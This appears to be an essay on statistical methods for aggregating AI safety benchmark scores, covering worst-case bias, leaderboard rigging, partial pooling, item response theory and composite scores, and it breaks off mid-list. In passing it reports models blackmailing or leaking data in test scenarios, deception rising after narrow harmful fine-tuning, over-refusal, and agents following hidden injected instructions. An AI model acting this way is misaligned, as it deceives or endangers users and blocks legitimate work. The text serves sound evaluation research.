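The highest of several measured unsafe rates is biased upward, as is the best score among many training methods. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 10% on each of five benchmarks with 100 prompts each, so each measured rate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard errors above their shared mean, so the measured worst case averages about 13.5%.

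With 20 such benchmarks, the expected highest rate would be about 15.6%, so testing a model on more kinds of harm makes it look less safe. With five benchmarks of 2,000 prompts, it would be about 10.8%. A tester can avoid the upward bias by using half the prompts to find the worst benchmark and the other half to measure its rate. The first half may pick the wrong benchmark, which would tend to make the estimate slightly too low, and the measurement uses only half as many prompts.

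The worst-case rate is noisy even when the worst benchmark is obvious. A's worst-case rate depends on the small benchmark alone, so it has that benchmark's standard error of 4.9 points.

### How many datasets a developer must train on

Aggregation rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a leaderboard's "instance-level robustness" as the smallest number of its datasets that a developer must train a given model on to put it at the top. The paper assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 100% and changes nothing else.

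When models are ranked by mean score, the developer picks the datasets with the most room for improvement and raises those scores until the total gain covers the gap to the leader. When they are ranked by median score, the developer needs to raise enough scores to the best rival's median. Pairwise majority requires the model to match or beat each rival on at least half the datasets. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. Without ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count.

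The researchers calculated the number for every model on two leaderboards of general ability. These are the medians:

| Rule | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate is hardest to manipulate because a model can gain only a limited number of places by perfecting its score on one dataset, however low that score was originally. In a small example from HELM Safety, Grok-4 could overtake Maverick and R1 under the macro-average or a worst-case rule by training on HarmBench alone, but under Borda it would need to train on two benchmarks.

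The medians describe a typical model, which may be far from the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of models that could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks is 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The differences between the rules are smaller here than in the medians, and their order changes. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence about which rule best resists manipulation by strong competitors.

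The assumptions also favor the developer, since training on test data may raise scores less than assumed and harm performance elsewhere. Gordienko and colleagues further prove that finding the optimal set of datasets is computationally hard in general under Borda, but this offers little protection in practice, because they found exact solutions for both leaderboards with standard software.

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025, however, its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and could change a lot with small differences in scores.

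## The case for a statistical model of the whole table

Averages, ranks and worst cases all treat each result in the table as exact. A macro-average, for example, gives a rate of 40% the same weight whether it was measured on 100 prompts or 2,000. A statistical model instead describes how the results arose. It assumes that each AI model has a true unsafe rate on each benchmark, that these rates vary across benchmarks and models and shift with retraining, and that a limited set of prompts measures them with some noise. Fitting the statistical model to the whole table lets estimates for small benchmarks draw on results from the others, and gives an error bar that can cover every source of variation the claim depends on.

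### Partial pooling

A tester can estimate each benchmark's rate from its own prompts alone, or assume that all benchmarks share one rate and pool them. Partial pooling is a compromise, and the data help decide how far it goes. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, do this with a beta-binomial model. They apply it to accuracy, but it works equally well for unsafe rates. If a checkpoint gives $u_k$ unsafe responses to the $n_k$ prompts of benchmark $k$, the model is

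$$u_k \sim \text{Binomial}(n_k, \theta_k), \qquad \theta_k \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the true unsafe rate on the benchmark. The beta distribution describes how the true rates vary across benchmarks, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For given values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimate of each rate is

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{u_k + \alpha}{n_k + \alpha + \beta}.$$

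This amounts to adding $\alpha+\beta$ imaginary prompts to every benchmark, $\alpha$ of them with unsafe responses. If $\alpha+\beta$ is 1,000, the estimated unsafe rate for a benchmark with 100 prompts moves most of the way to the common mean, while the estimate for one with 20,000 hardly moves. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the data and a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before anyone sees the results.

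In the running example, model A's rates of 40%, 10% and 2% are so different that matching their mean and spread gives an $\alpha+\beta$ of only about 2.6. Model A's estimated rate on the small benchmark therefore barely changes, from 40% to 39.4%. Model B's rates of 10%, 10% and 8% differ by no more than chance would explain, so the best fit pools them completely and puts all three at 8.4%. A full Bayesian analysis would pool them only partially, because it also allows for real differences too small to detect in these data.

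Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulated comparison of two systems on three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. One system has a true accuracy of 50% on every task. The other has 52.5% on the 200-question task and 50% on the rest, so its true lead in the macro-average is 0.83 percentage points. In the simulated results, the better system gets 115 of the 200 questions right and the other gets 100, and both get exactly half right on the larger tasks.

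Without partial pooling, the 95% confidence interval for the better system's lead runs from −1.0 to +5.9 points, and the smallest task contributes about 97% of the variance. With the beta-binomial model, the interval runs from +0.3 to +2.1 points, which excludes zero and contains the true value.

However, most of that success comes from the priors. They have the same effect as adding about 4,000 imaginary questions per task, which the weaker system answers with 50% accuracy and the better one with 52.5%, so the analysis favored the better system from the start. If both systems had been given the 50% prior, the estimated lead would be about 0.1 points, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to +1.0. The simulation shows that good prior information can make up for a small test, but not that partial pooling would have identified the better system without it.

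Longjohn and colleagues found that the beta-binomial model changed very little with weak priors and larger tests. They compared vision models on 19 tasks, the smallest with 711 test images, using responses simulated to match published accuracies. The top vision model averaged 68.0% with or without the beta-binomial model, and the intervals were nearly the same. Partial pooling is more useful for a suite like MÖVE, which had a dataset of only 40 items.

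### The variance of a panel average

Borrowing information between benchmarks improves the estimates for one checkpoint. A claim about a training method also depends on which models the researchers tested and how each training run turned out. Suppose they test $J$ models with $T$ training seeds each, and write the result for seed $t$ of model $j$ as

$$X_{j,t} = \mu + a_j + b_{j,t} + e_{j,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models of interest, $a_j$ is how far model $j$ differs from it, $b_{j,t}$ is the effect of the training seed, and $e_{j,t}$ is the error from using a limited number of prompts. Averaging over a model's seeds divides the variance of the last two terms by $T$, but leaves $a_j$ alone, because it is the same in every run of that model. Averaging over models then divides everything by $J$. If all the terms are independent, the variance of the panel average is

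$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{JT} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{JT}.$$

In a hypothetical evaluation of four models with three seeds each, the standard deviation is 10 points between models and 5 between seeds. Prompt noise is 1.8 points per checkpoint, about what 280 prompts would give at an unsafe rate of 10%.

| The claim is about | Variance | Standard error |
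|---|---|---|
| Models in general | 25 + 2.08 + 0.27 | 5.2 points |
| These four models, if retrained | 2.08 + 0.27 | 1.5 points |
| These twelve checkpoints | 0.27 | 0.5 points |

Statisticians call the models "random" when the claim is about models in general and "fixed" when it is about these four. An average improvement of 6 points would be four standard errors from zero for the four models, but barely more than one for models in general. The claim that a method "makes language models safer" is about models in general, so it needs the standard error of 5.2 points, even if the paper's error bars show 0.5.

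The formula also shows that adding models would help more than adding seeds. Going from three seeds per model to thirty would reduce the standard error for models in general only from 5.2 to 5.0 points. Using the original twelve runs to train twelve different models would reduce it to 3.3, although the researchers could no longer separate seed effects from differences between models.

The earlier example is more extreme. The method changed model C's unsafe rate by −28 points and model D's by +16, an average of −6. That average has a standard error of about 1.4 points as an estimate for those two models and 22 points as an estimate for models in general.

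### Prompts shared by all checkpoints

The last term of the formula assumes that prompt errors are independent across checkpoints. This would be reasonable if each checkpoint answered its own random set of prompts, but researchers nearly always give every checkpoint the same prompts. If those prompts happen to include unusually effective jailbreaks, every checkpoint looks worse, and averaging over checkpoints can't remove the error.

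If the prompt errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the last term becomes

$$\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{JT}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the prompt noise in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the standard error for the four models rises from 1.5 to 2.0. The standard error for models in general hardly changes, because most of it comes from the spread between models. Only more prompts can reduce the shared part of the prompt noise.

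### Paired comparisons

Shared prompts are a problem for estimating a rate but an advantage for comparing two. For models A and B tested on the same prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

where the last term is the shared variation that pairing removes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit across many pairs of models and many tests with right and wrong answers. Wang separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. These are Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of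 them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The combination works well because data noise is small once the models are paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it was about a sixth of the prediction noise when Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The paired difference between those runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints of each run.

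Without pairing, repeated answers help less. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on each question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeating the answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Under the same assumption, three answers to each of 100 prompts, as in *The Tokens Strike Back*, would give an estimate as precise as one answer to each of 180 prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, Miller shows that it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't reduce. Wang similarly found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made data noise larger than prediction noise but left the total about the same.

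All of Wang's results come from tests of correctness. A model with strong safety training may refuse the same request nearly every time, in which case repeated answers would add less and the number of prompts would matter more.

Researchers can also pair results by model. Kim and Lee's MAPES beats the best competitor on each of four models, by a mean of 2.4 points with a standard deviation of only 0.9. If the four models resemble a random sample, that mean has a standard error of about 0.44 even as an estimate for models in general. In a comparison of methods, $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the spread in the effect across models, which can be much smaller than the spread in the models' scores.

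### Which level to resample

Medians, worst cases and ranks have no simple formula for a standard error, so researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw items at random from the original dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset in which some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the headline number, repeat both steps thousands of times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. This standard error covers only the variation in whatever they redraw.

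Longjohn and colleagues resample test items and keep the trained models fixed, arguing that a user deploys one particular trained model. A claim about retraining the same models requires resampling the training runs within each model, and a claim about models in general requires resampling whole models, each with all its runs. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method for experiments with several training runs, resamples training seeds and test items together.

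A bootstrap should resample related items together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples each question with all its paraphrases. For a paired comparison, every model must also receive the same resampled prompts. A bootstrap over very few units gives an error bar that is too small. With four models, it underestimates the variance between them by a quarter on average.

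*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured how much scores vary across languages, test questions and sampling seeds. Four models answered questions in twelve languages, five times each. The spread between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Redrawing the test questions moved a language's score by 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, and a new sampling seed moved it by 0.4 to 0.8. An error bar for performance across languages would therefore be far too narrow if it covered only questions and seeds.

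Sälevä and colleagues also compared six versions of three smaller models at finding names in text, using 61 datasets. With the datasets fixed, 13 of the 15 differences between versions were larger than two standard errors. When they instead drew ten datasets at random each time, only 8 were. For the pair with the largest difference relative to its standard error, that ratio fell from 41.7 to 3.6. Part of this drop occurs because ten datasets give a noisier average than 61, so the smaller ratios describe what someone with ten similar tasks could expect, not the uncertainty in the full benchmark.

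Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, found a similar gap on MMLU. Across six models, the usual 95% margin of error for the macro-average over its 57 subjects was 0.7 to 0.8 points. A beta-binomial model that treats the subjects as draws from a larger population gave margins of 3.3 to 5.3 points. These wider margins come from a deliberately cautious bound, so they aren't strictly comparable with the usual ones, but an ordinary margin calculated from the spread of subject scores would still be about 2.5 to 4.4 points.

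Someone who only wants to know the score on MMLU itself does not need the wider margins. Lin and colleagues show that, with at least 95% probability, a random 5,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions give a pooled score within 1.54 points of the score on all of them. This calculation does not include differences between subjects, because the target is a fixed set of questions.

### Overdispersion

The usual standard error of a rate treats every response as an independent draw with the same chance of being unsafe. Results are overdispersed when they vary more than that. In the beta-binomial model, the variance of a measured rate is

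$$\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\right).$$

With 100 prompts and an unsafe rate of 10%, the usual standard error is 3 points. If $\alpha+\beta$ is 99, the factor in brackets is 1.99 and the standard error rises to 4.2 points.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, looked for overdispersion in repeated runs of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. They began with a model that separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task, as item response theory does, and added one parameter for extra variation. The added parameter greatly improved the fit on both tests. The agents' ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A tester who ignores overdispersion may therefore rank the agents correctly but be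 too confident about the differences between agents with similar scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Hierarchical models at the UK AI Security Institute

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for models of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, developed the framework for evaluations with nested data, where answers belong to prompts, prompts to tasks, and tasks to broader domains. Such a model can estimate a rate at every level, with partial pooling between groups.

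*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies similar models at the institute to decide when a test has collected enough data. The program keeps sampling only where the estimate is still uncertain. In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned answers per item, it would have skipped 57 to 97% of the answers. The final scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

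Stopping early is risky when failures are rare, since a test may end before the first one appears. Pilditch's program therefore multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five when the measured rate is below 1%, which delays stopping. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so they provide little evidence about rare unsafe responses. Pilditch did test the safeguard separately, though.

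### Four models and an unknown spread

A tester with four models has to estimate the spread between models from four numbers, whereas the panel average example treated it as known to be 10 points. If those four numbers have a standard deviation of 10 points and come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 6 to 37 points. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the margin of error for models in general from about ±10 points to ±17. Lin and colleagues had the same problem with MMLU's four broad domains, so they treated the domains as fixed to avoid estimating a spread from only four.

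A prior can supply the missing information, but the estimate then depends on the prior. By default, Pilditch gives the average log-odds of success in a group a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. This puts 95% of the probability on rates between 5% and 95%, which is reasonable for a test of ability. An unsafe rate of 0.1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean, so with few prompts this prior would pull the estimate upward. Users can change the default, and anyone reporting a low unsafe rate should show how much the result depends on the prior.

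A more basic objection is that researchers don't draw models at random. They use the models they can afford to train or have access to, and several may come from the same developer and share much of their training data. Four closely related models provide less information about models in general than the formula assumes. Chen and colleagues chose models because they had the most room for improvement, which also biases the average in a way no standard error can correct. The 5.2 points in the example are best read as the uncertainty if the panel were a random sample, and the real uncertainty could be greater.

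### The weights remain a choice

A statistical model estimates the unsafe rate on each benchmark, but it doesn't determine how much each benchmark should count in the headline result. In Longjohn and colleagues' vision data, a model called Rotation ranked sixth on the plain average of the 19 tasks but first when tasks about the structure of a scene, such as judging an object's distance, had most of the weight.

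They suggest showing the result for every possible set of weights. Their charts color each set by the winning model, and leave it gray if the top two are too close to separate, for example within two standard errors. We can do the same for models A and B in the running example, leaving out the middle benchmark, where they tie. B is clearly safer if the large benchmark has less than about 3 times the weight of the small one, and A is clearly safer if the large benchmark has more than about 7.6 times the weight. Between those values, we can't tell from the 2,500 prompts which model is safer.

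## Whether safety benchmarks measure one thing

When several benchmarks measure the same thing, each with some noise, their mean is usually a better estimate of it than any single result. If they measure different things, the mean doesn't estimate any common quantity and may not describe any of them. A tester can also publish only the full table, with a rate and an error bar for each benchmark, and not combine the results.

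In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested commercial models in ten domains with 25 prompts each, using a tool that his company sells. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2% safe. Across all 20, the average was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Their mean, 60%, is far from both. With ten equally weighted domains, a model could fail every privacy prompt and still score 90%.

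Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, come close to rejecting composite scores. They accept that a composite may be good enough for a rough overall ranking, but argue that nobody should read a score as measuring a single attribute without evidence that it does. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise assumes that safety benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying competence.

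An average can still be meaningful when benchmarks don't measure a common attribute. Expected harm per request, for example, combines very different harms, but calculating it requires weights that testers rarely know. This matters less if the benchmarks rank models alike, because almost any weights will then give the same ranking. Otherwise, the choice of weights can change the result.

### How item response theory works

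Item response theory was developed for testing people. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question. In the version that most of these studies use, the probability that model $m$ gives the response that prompt $j$ rewards is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}} .$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's "ability", which on a safety test means its tendency to give the rewarded response. The prompt's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of giving that response. The prompt's discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. For a prompt of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2, but 62% if it is 0.5.

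Researchers estimate all these numbers together from the table of responses. If a benchmark measures one thing, a single ability score per model should predict the responses well. If some models do well on one group of prompts and others do well on another, even after allowing for difficulty, predicting the responses requires two or more ability scores per model.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

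In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

One factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks most closely tied to each:

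| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

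A single factor fits the correlations poorly, but the statistical criteria differ on whether two factors are enough or three are needed. Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

The factor names are also provisional. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, so its grouping with TruthfulQA is surprising. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score responses by matching text strings, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

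### What the factors imply for equal weights

The average gives each of the eight benchmarks equal weight. Suppose further training makes a model refuse more of everything, so that it gains 10 points each on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average rises by 2.5 points, although it may only have become more cautious. If the suite included just one of the three benchmarks on which the model gained, the gain and the loss would cancel. More caution therefore raises the average partly because researchers have written more tests of harmful compliance than of needless refusal.

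Averaging within each factor first would keep similar benchmarks from gaining extra weight as a group, much as UniSAFE's two-level average does for categories. But someone would then have to decide how to count OR-Bench-Hard, which belongs to the refusal factor but whose scores move in the opposite direction from the others.

Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score in a composite with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench raises the average correlation between the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. A short test of 25 well-chosen prompts then reproduces the composite's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79.

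However, even if a composite measures one thing, a higher score isn't necessarily better. The reversed composite measures strictness well, which is useful for describing a model, but a model that refused every request would get full marks. A developer who trained a model to maximize the score would therefore end up with one that refuses everything.

### HarmBench itself

Stewart and colleagues looked for a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in HELM Safety's records for 81 models. Three of the four candidate datasets were unsuitable because models passed 92 to 94% of the prompts on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

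The researchers fitted several statistical models to 80% of the HarmBench responses and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single ability assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text raised this to about 77%.

Most of the improvement from using two abilities instead of one seems to come from copyright prompts. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.79 with ability on requests with context, but only at 0.45 with ability on copyright. The researchers suggest that whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorized them, rather than whether it recognizes the request as harmful. When they removed the copyright prompts, using two abilities still improved predictions in all five trials, but only from about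 75% to 76%.

This makes the no-composite view harder to apply consistently. A table that lists HarmBench in one column already contains a composite, in which copyright gets a quarter of the weight. Splitting that column by type of request would help, but each new column would still be an average, based on fewer prompts.

### Agents ranked three ways

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 models had usable results on three of them. R-Judge asks a model to identify unsafe behavior in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. In these results, 1 is the safest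 score:

| | R-Judge, harmless records judged correctly | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

A model can rank very differently on different safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but is last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of skill, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

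Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree because they test different behavior, and don't regard this as a fault in any of them. They also make no claim about the number of underlying factors, because 18 models are too few. Correlations from few models can be misleading. In an earlier result from seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models it was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

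The audit also shows that a single column can mislead. R-Judge's official score is F1, applied to the "unsafe" label. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} .$$

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, this comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

### Small models and ambiguous responses

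*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) compared five suites on 26 small open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Four of the suites score a harmful response 0, an ambiguous or irrelevant one 0.5, and a safe one 1. The fifth, BBQ, uses accuracy.

The researchers found that model rankings varied from suite to suite. As a rough measure of this variation, the rank correlation between their published mean scores is 0.72 for AirBench and HarmBench, 0.56 for SALAD-Bench and HarmBench, and 0.32 for AirBench and SALAD-Bench. All three correlations are positive, so the suites have something in common, but changing the suite would reorder many models.

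The benchmarks may have something other than safety in common. Many of these models write text too confused to count as either harmful or safe. On AirBench, OPT-125M gave harmful responses to 11% of prompts, safe ones to 8% and ambiguous ones to 81%. It ranks tenth by mean score, second if ambiguous responses count as safe, and last if they count as harmful. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common for harder prompts and less fluent responses, so the scores partly measure how well a model can write.

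Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous responses on AirBench, so this problem affects them much less. Several of the 26 models are also old, including four versions of GPT-2 from 2019. The study is a better guide to small models on phones and other devices than to the models behind large chatbots.

### One misalignment rate and eight behaviors

In emergent misalignment, harmful training in one narrow area makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Researchers who study it usually report the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared this rate with separate results for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with weapons. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 prompts. They trained eight open models once on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 trained models.

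For each behavior, they measured how far the misaligned rate moved toward 100%. If $r$ is the rate before training and $r'$ the rate after it, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r} .$$

A rise from 60% to 77% is a shift of 0.425. The rate on the eight questions correlated strongly with the mean shift across behaviors (0.84), but it was a poor indicator of which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, the median gap on the behavior where they differed most was 0.28. Chance variation in the choice of test prompts would produce a gap of about 0.07.

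Training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, even though discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on one of the mathematics datasets also gave zero, although deception shifted by 0.31.

EMERGE's own composite can be just as uninformative. Gemma 4 31B has the second-lowest mean shift of the eight models, at 0.079, but its shift in deception is 0.425, while the other seven behaviors average 0.024. Someone choosing a model that resists harmful training might pick Gemma based on the composite without learning about its shift in deception.

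Each combination had only one training seed, so some of the differences between trained models could be due to chance. The eight questions are also a separate short test, not an average of the eight behaviors. The study shows that a single number can hide a model's profile but can also track the overall amount of misbehavior reasonably well.

### The case for publishing a summary

A defender of composites can accept all of this evidence and still object to publishing only a table. A company has to choose one model, and a regulator has to approve a model or not. Unless one model is at least as good on every benchmark, choosing between two models means giving some results more weight than others. Readers who don't get a summary will make their own, probably by counting wins or taking a plain mean, and they may never state the weights. Others can criticize the weights in a published composite.

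A table also makes it easier to quote results selectively. A developer whose model resembled the average in Contreras's study could advertise 95.7% on misinformation and leave out its privacy score. If the testers define a composite in advance, everyone can quote the same figure.

The statistical objection concerns false alarms. Suppose a developer retrains a model and compares the two versions on 30 benchmarks, using a separate test at the 5% level for each. If nothing has changed, the expected number of "significant" differences is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

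$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\% .$$

About half of these false differences will look like declines in safety, and a critic can always find one to quote.

The Bonferroni correction can control this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 30 would need a p-value below 0.17%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but real changes become harder to detect. A true change of three standard errors on one benchmark would be significant about 85% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 44% of the time after the correction.

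Stewart and colleagues checked 398 HarmBench prompts for differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Testing each prompt at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance alone, so they instead simulated 5,000 tables with no real differences, recorded the largest difference in each, and set the cutoff so that only 5% of those differences exceeded it. Thirteen prompts passed the cutoff when they compared models with similar overall ability, but only one did when they compared models with similar ability on the same type of request.

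A composite avoids the multiple-comparisons problem because it needs only one test, and it can detect changes that separate tests miss. Suppose all 30 benchmarks get worse by one standard error, with independent errors of equal size. Each separate test has only about a 17% chance of detecting its change, even without a correction. The mean of the 30 falls by $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, of its own standard errors, so a single test on it would almost certainly detect the decline.

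But if one benchmark gets worse by five standard errors and the other 29 stay the same, the mean moves by only $5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.9$ of its own standard error. A separate test of that benchmark would detect the change easily, even after correction for multiple comparisons. A composite is therefore better at detecting small changes spread over many benchmarks than a large change in one.

A tester can publish both a composite score and the separate results behind it. Domingues and colleagues use EMERGE's composite only to rank the models, and present the eight separate shifts as the main result. Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate abilities where benchmarks diverge and justifying the weights in any composite. Publishing both doesn't help readers who look only at the headline score, so a large decline in safety on a serious harm should appear beside it.

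### Prediction as a test

Researchers could test part of the main disagreement, which is whether a composite score predicts failures on new benchmarks, or in real use, better than its component scores do. A suitable study would record several dozen models' results on a benchmark suite and their rates of unsafe behavior outside it. The researchers would use some of the models to fit one forecast of those rates from the composite and another from the separate scores, then compare the forecasts' errors on the remaining models, preferably ones from different developers.

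Testing on new models is essential because a forecast from separate scores has more weights to estimate than one from the composite, and with eight benchmarks and 20 models it could easily fit noise. The composite might then predict better even though the benchmarks measure different things, and it would be the more useful number until there were data from more models.

Wang and colleagues come closest to such a study. They compared each agent benchmark with two outside tests, one of resistance to jailbreaks and one of whether a model blackmails people or leaks information in fictional scenarios. These are rank correlations for 19 to 21 models, adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests:

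| | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | +0.72 | +0.13 |
| InjecAgent | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| R-Judge, harmless records | −0.11 | +0.37 |

Only the 0.72 correlation is clearly different from zero, and it is partly expected because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests.

The researchers didn't test a composite, but its performance can be roughly estimated from the median correlation between their benchmarks, which was 0.22. If every pair of the three had that correlation, an equally weighted average of standardized scores would correlate at about 0.39 with resisting jailbreaks and 0.38 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. For jailbreaks, AgentHarm alone would be a much better predictor. For blackmail and leaks, the average would be about as good as the best single benchmark, and a tester wouldn't need to know in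 advance which one that was.

Predicting failures in real use would also require production data. The researchers who forecast GPT-5.4's misbehavior had such data, but they didn't compare their forecasts for each category with forecasts from a composite score.

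## Whether models and training runs agree enough to be averaged

A panel average predicts what a method will do to a new model only if models respond to the method in similar ways. The four checkpoints in the invented example didn't, and the mean of −6 described none of them. Several recent experiments help show whether real models and training runs disagree that much.

### Six models, run four ways

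Many products don't send a user's question straight to a model. They use a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times to produce one answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. The study covers six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2. Each answered items from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a mix of harmful and harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, and a sycophancy test. The sycophancy items describe a user with strong views, ask for an opinion and offer a choice of answers. Each model answered in four ways:

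- directly, in a single call
- with ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator
- with a critic, a second call to the same model that checks the first answer, after which the model may revise it once
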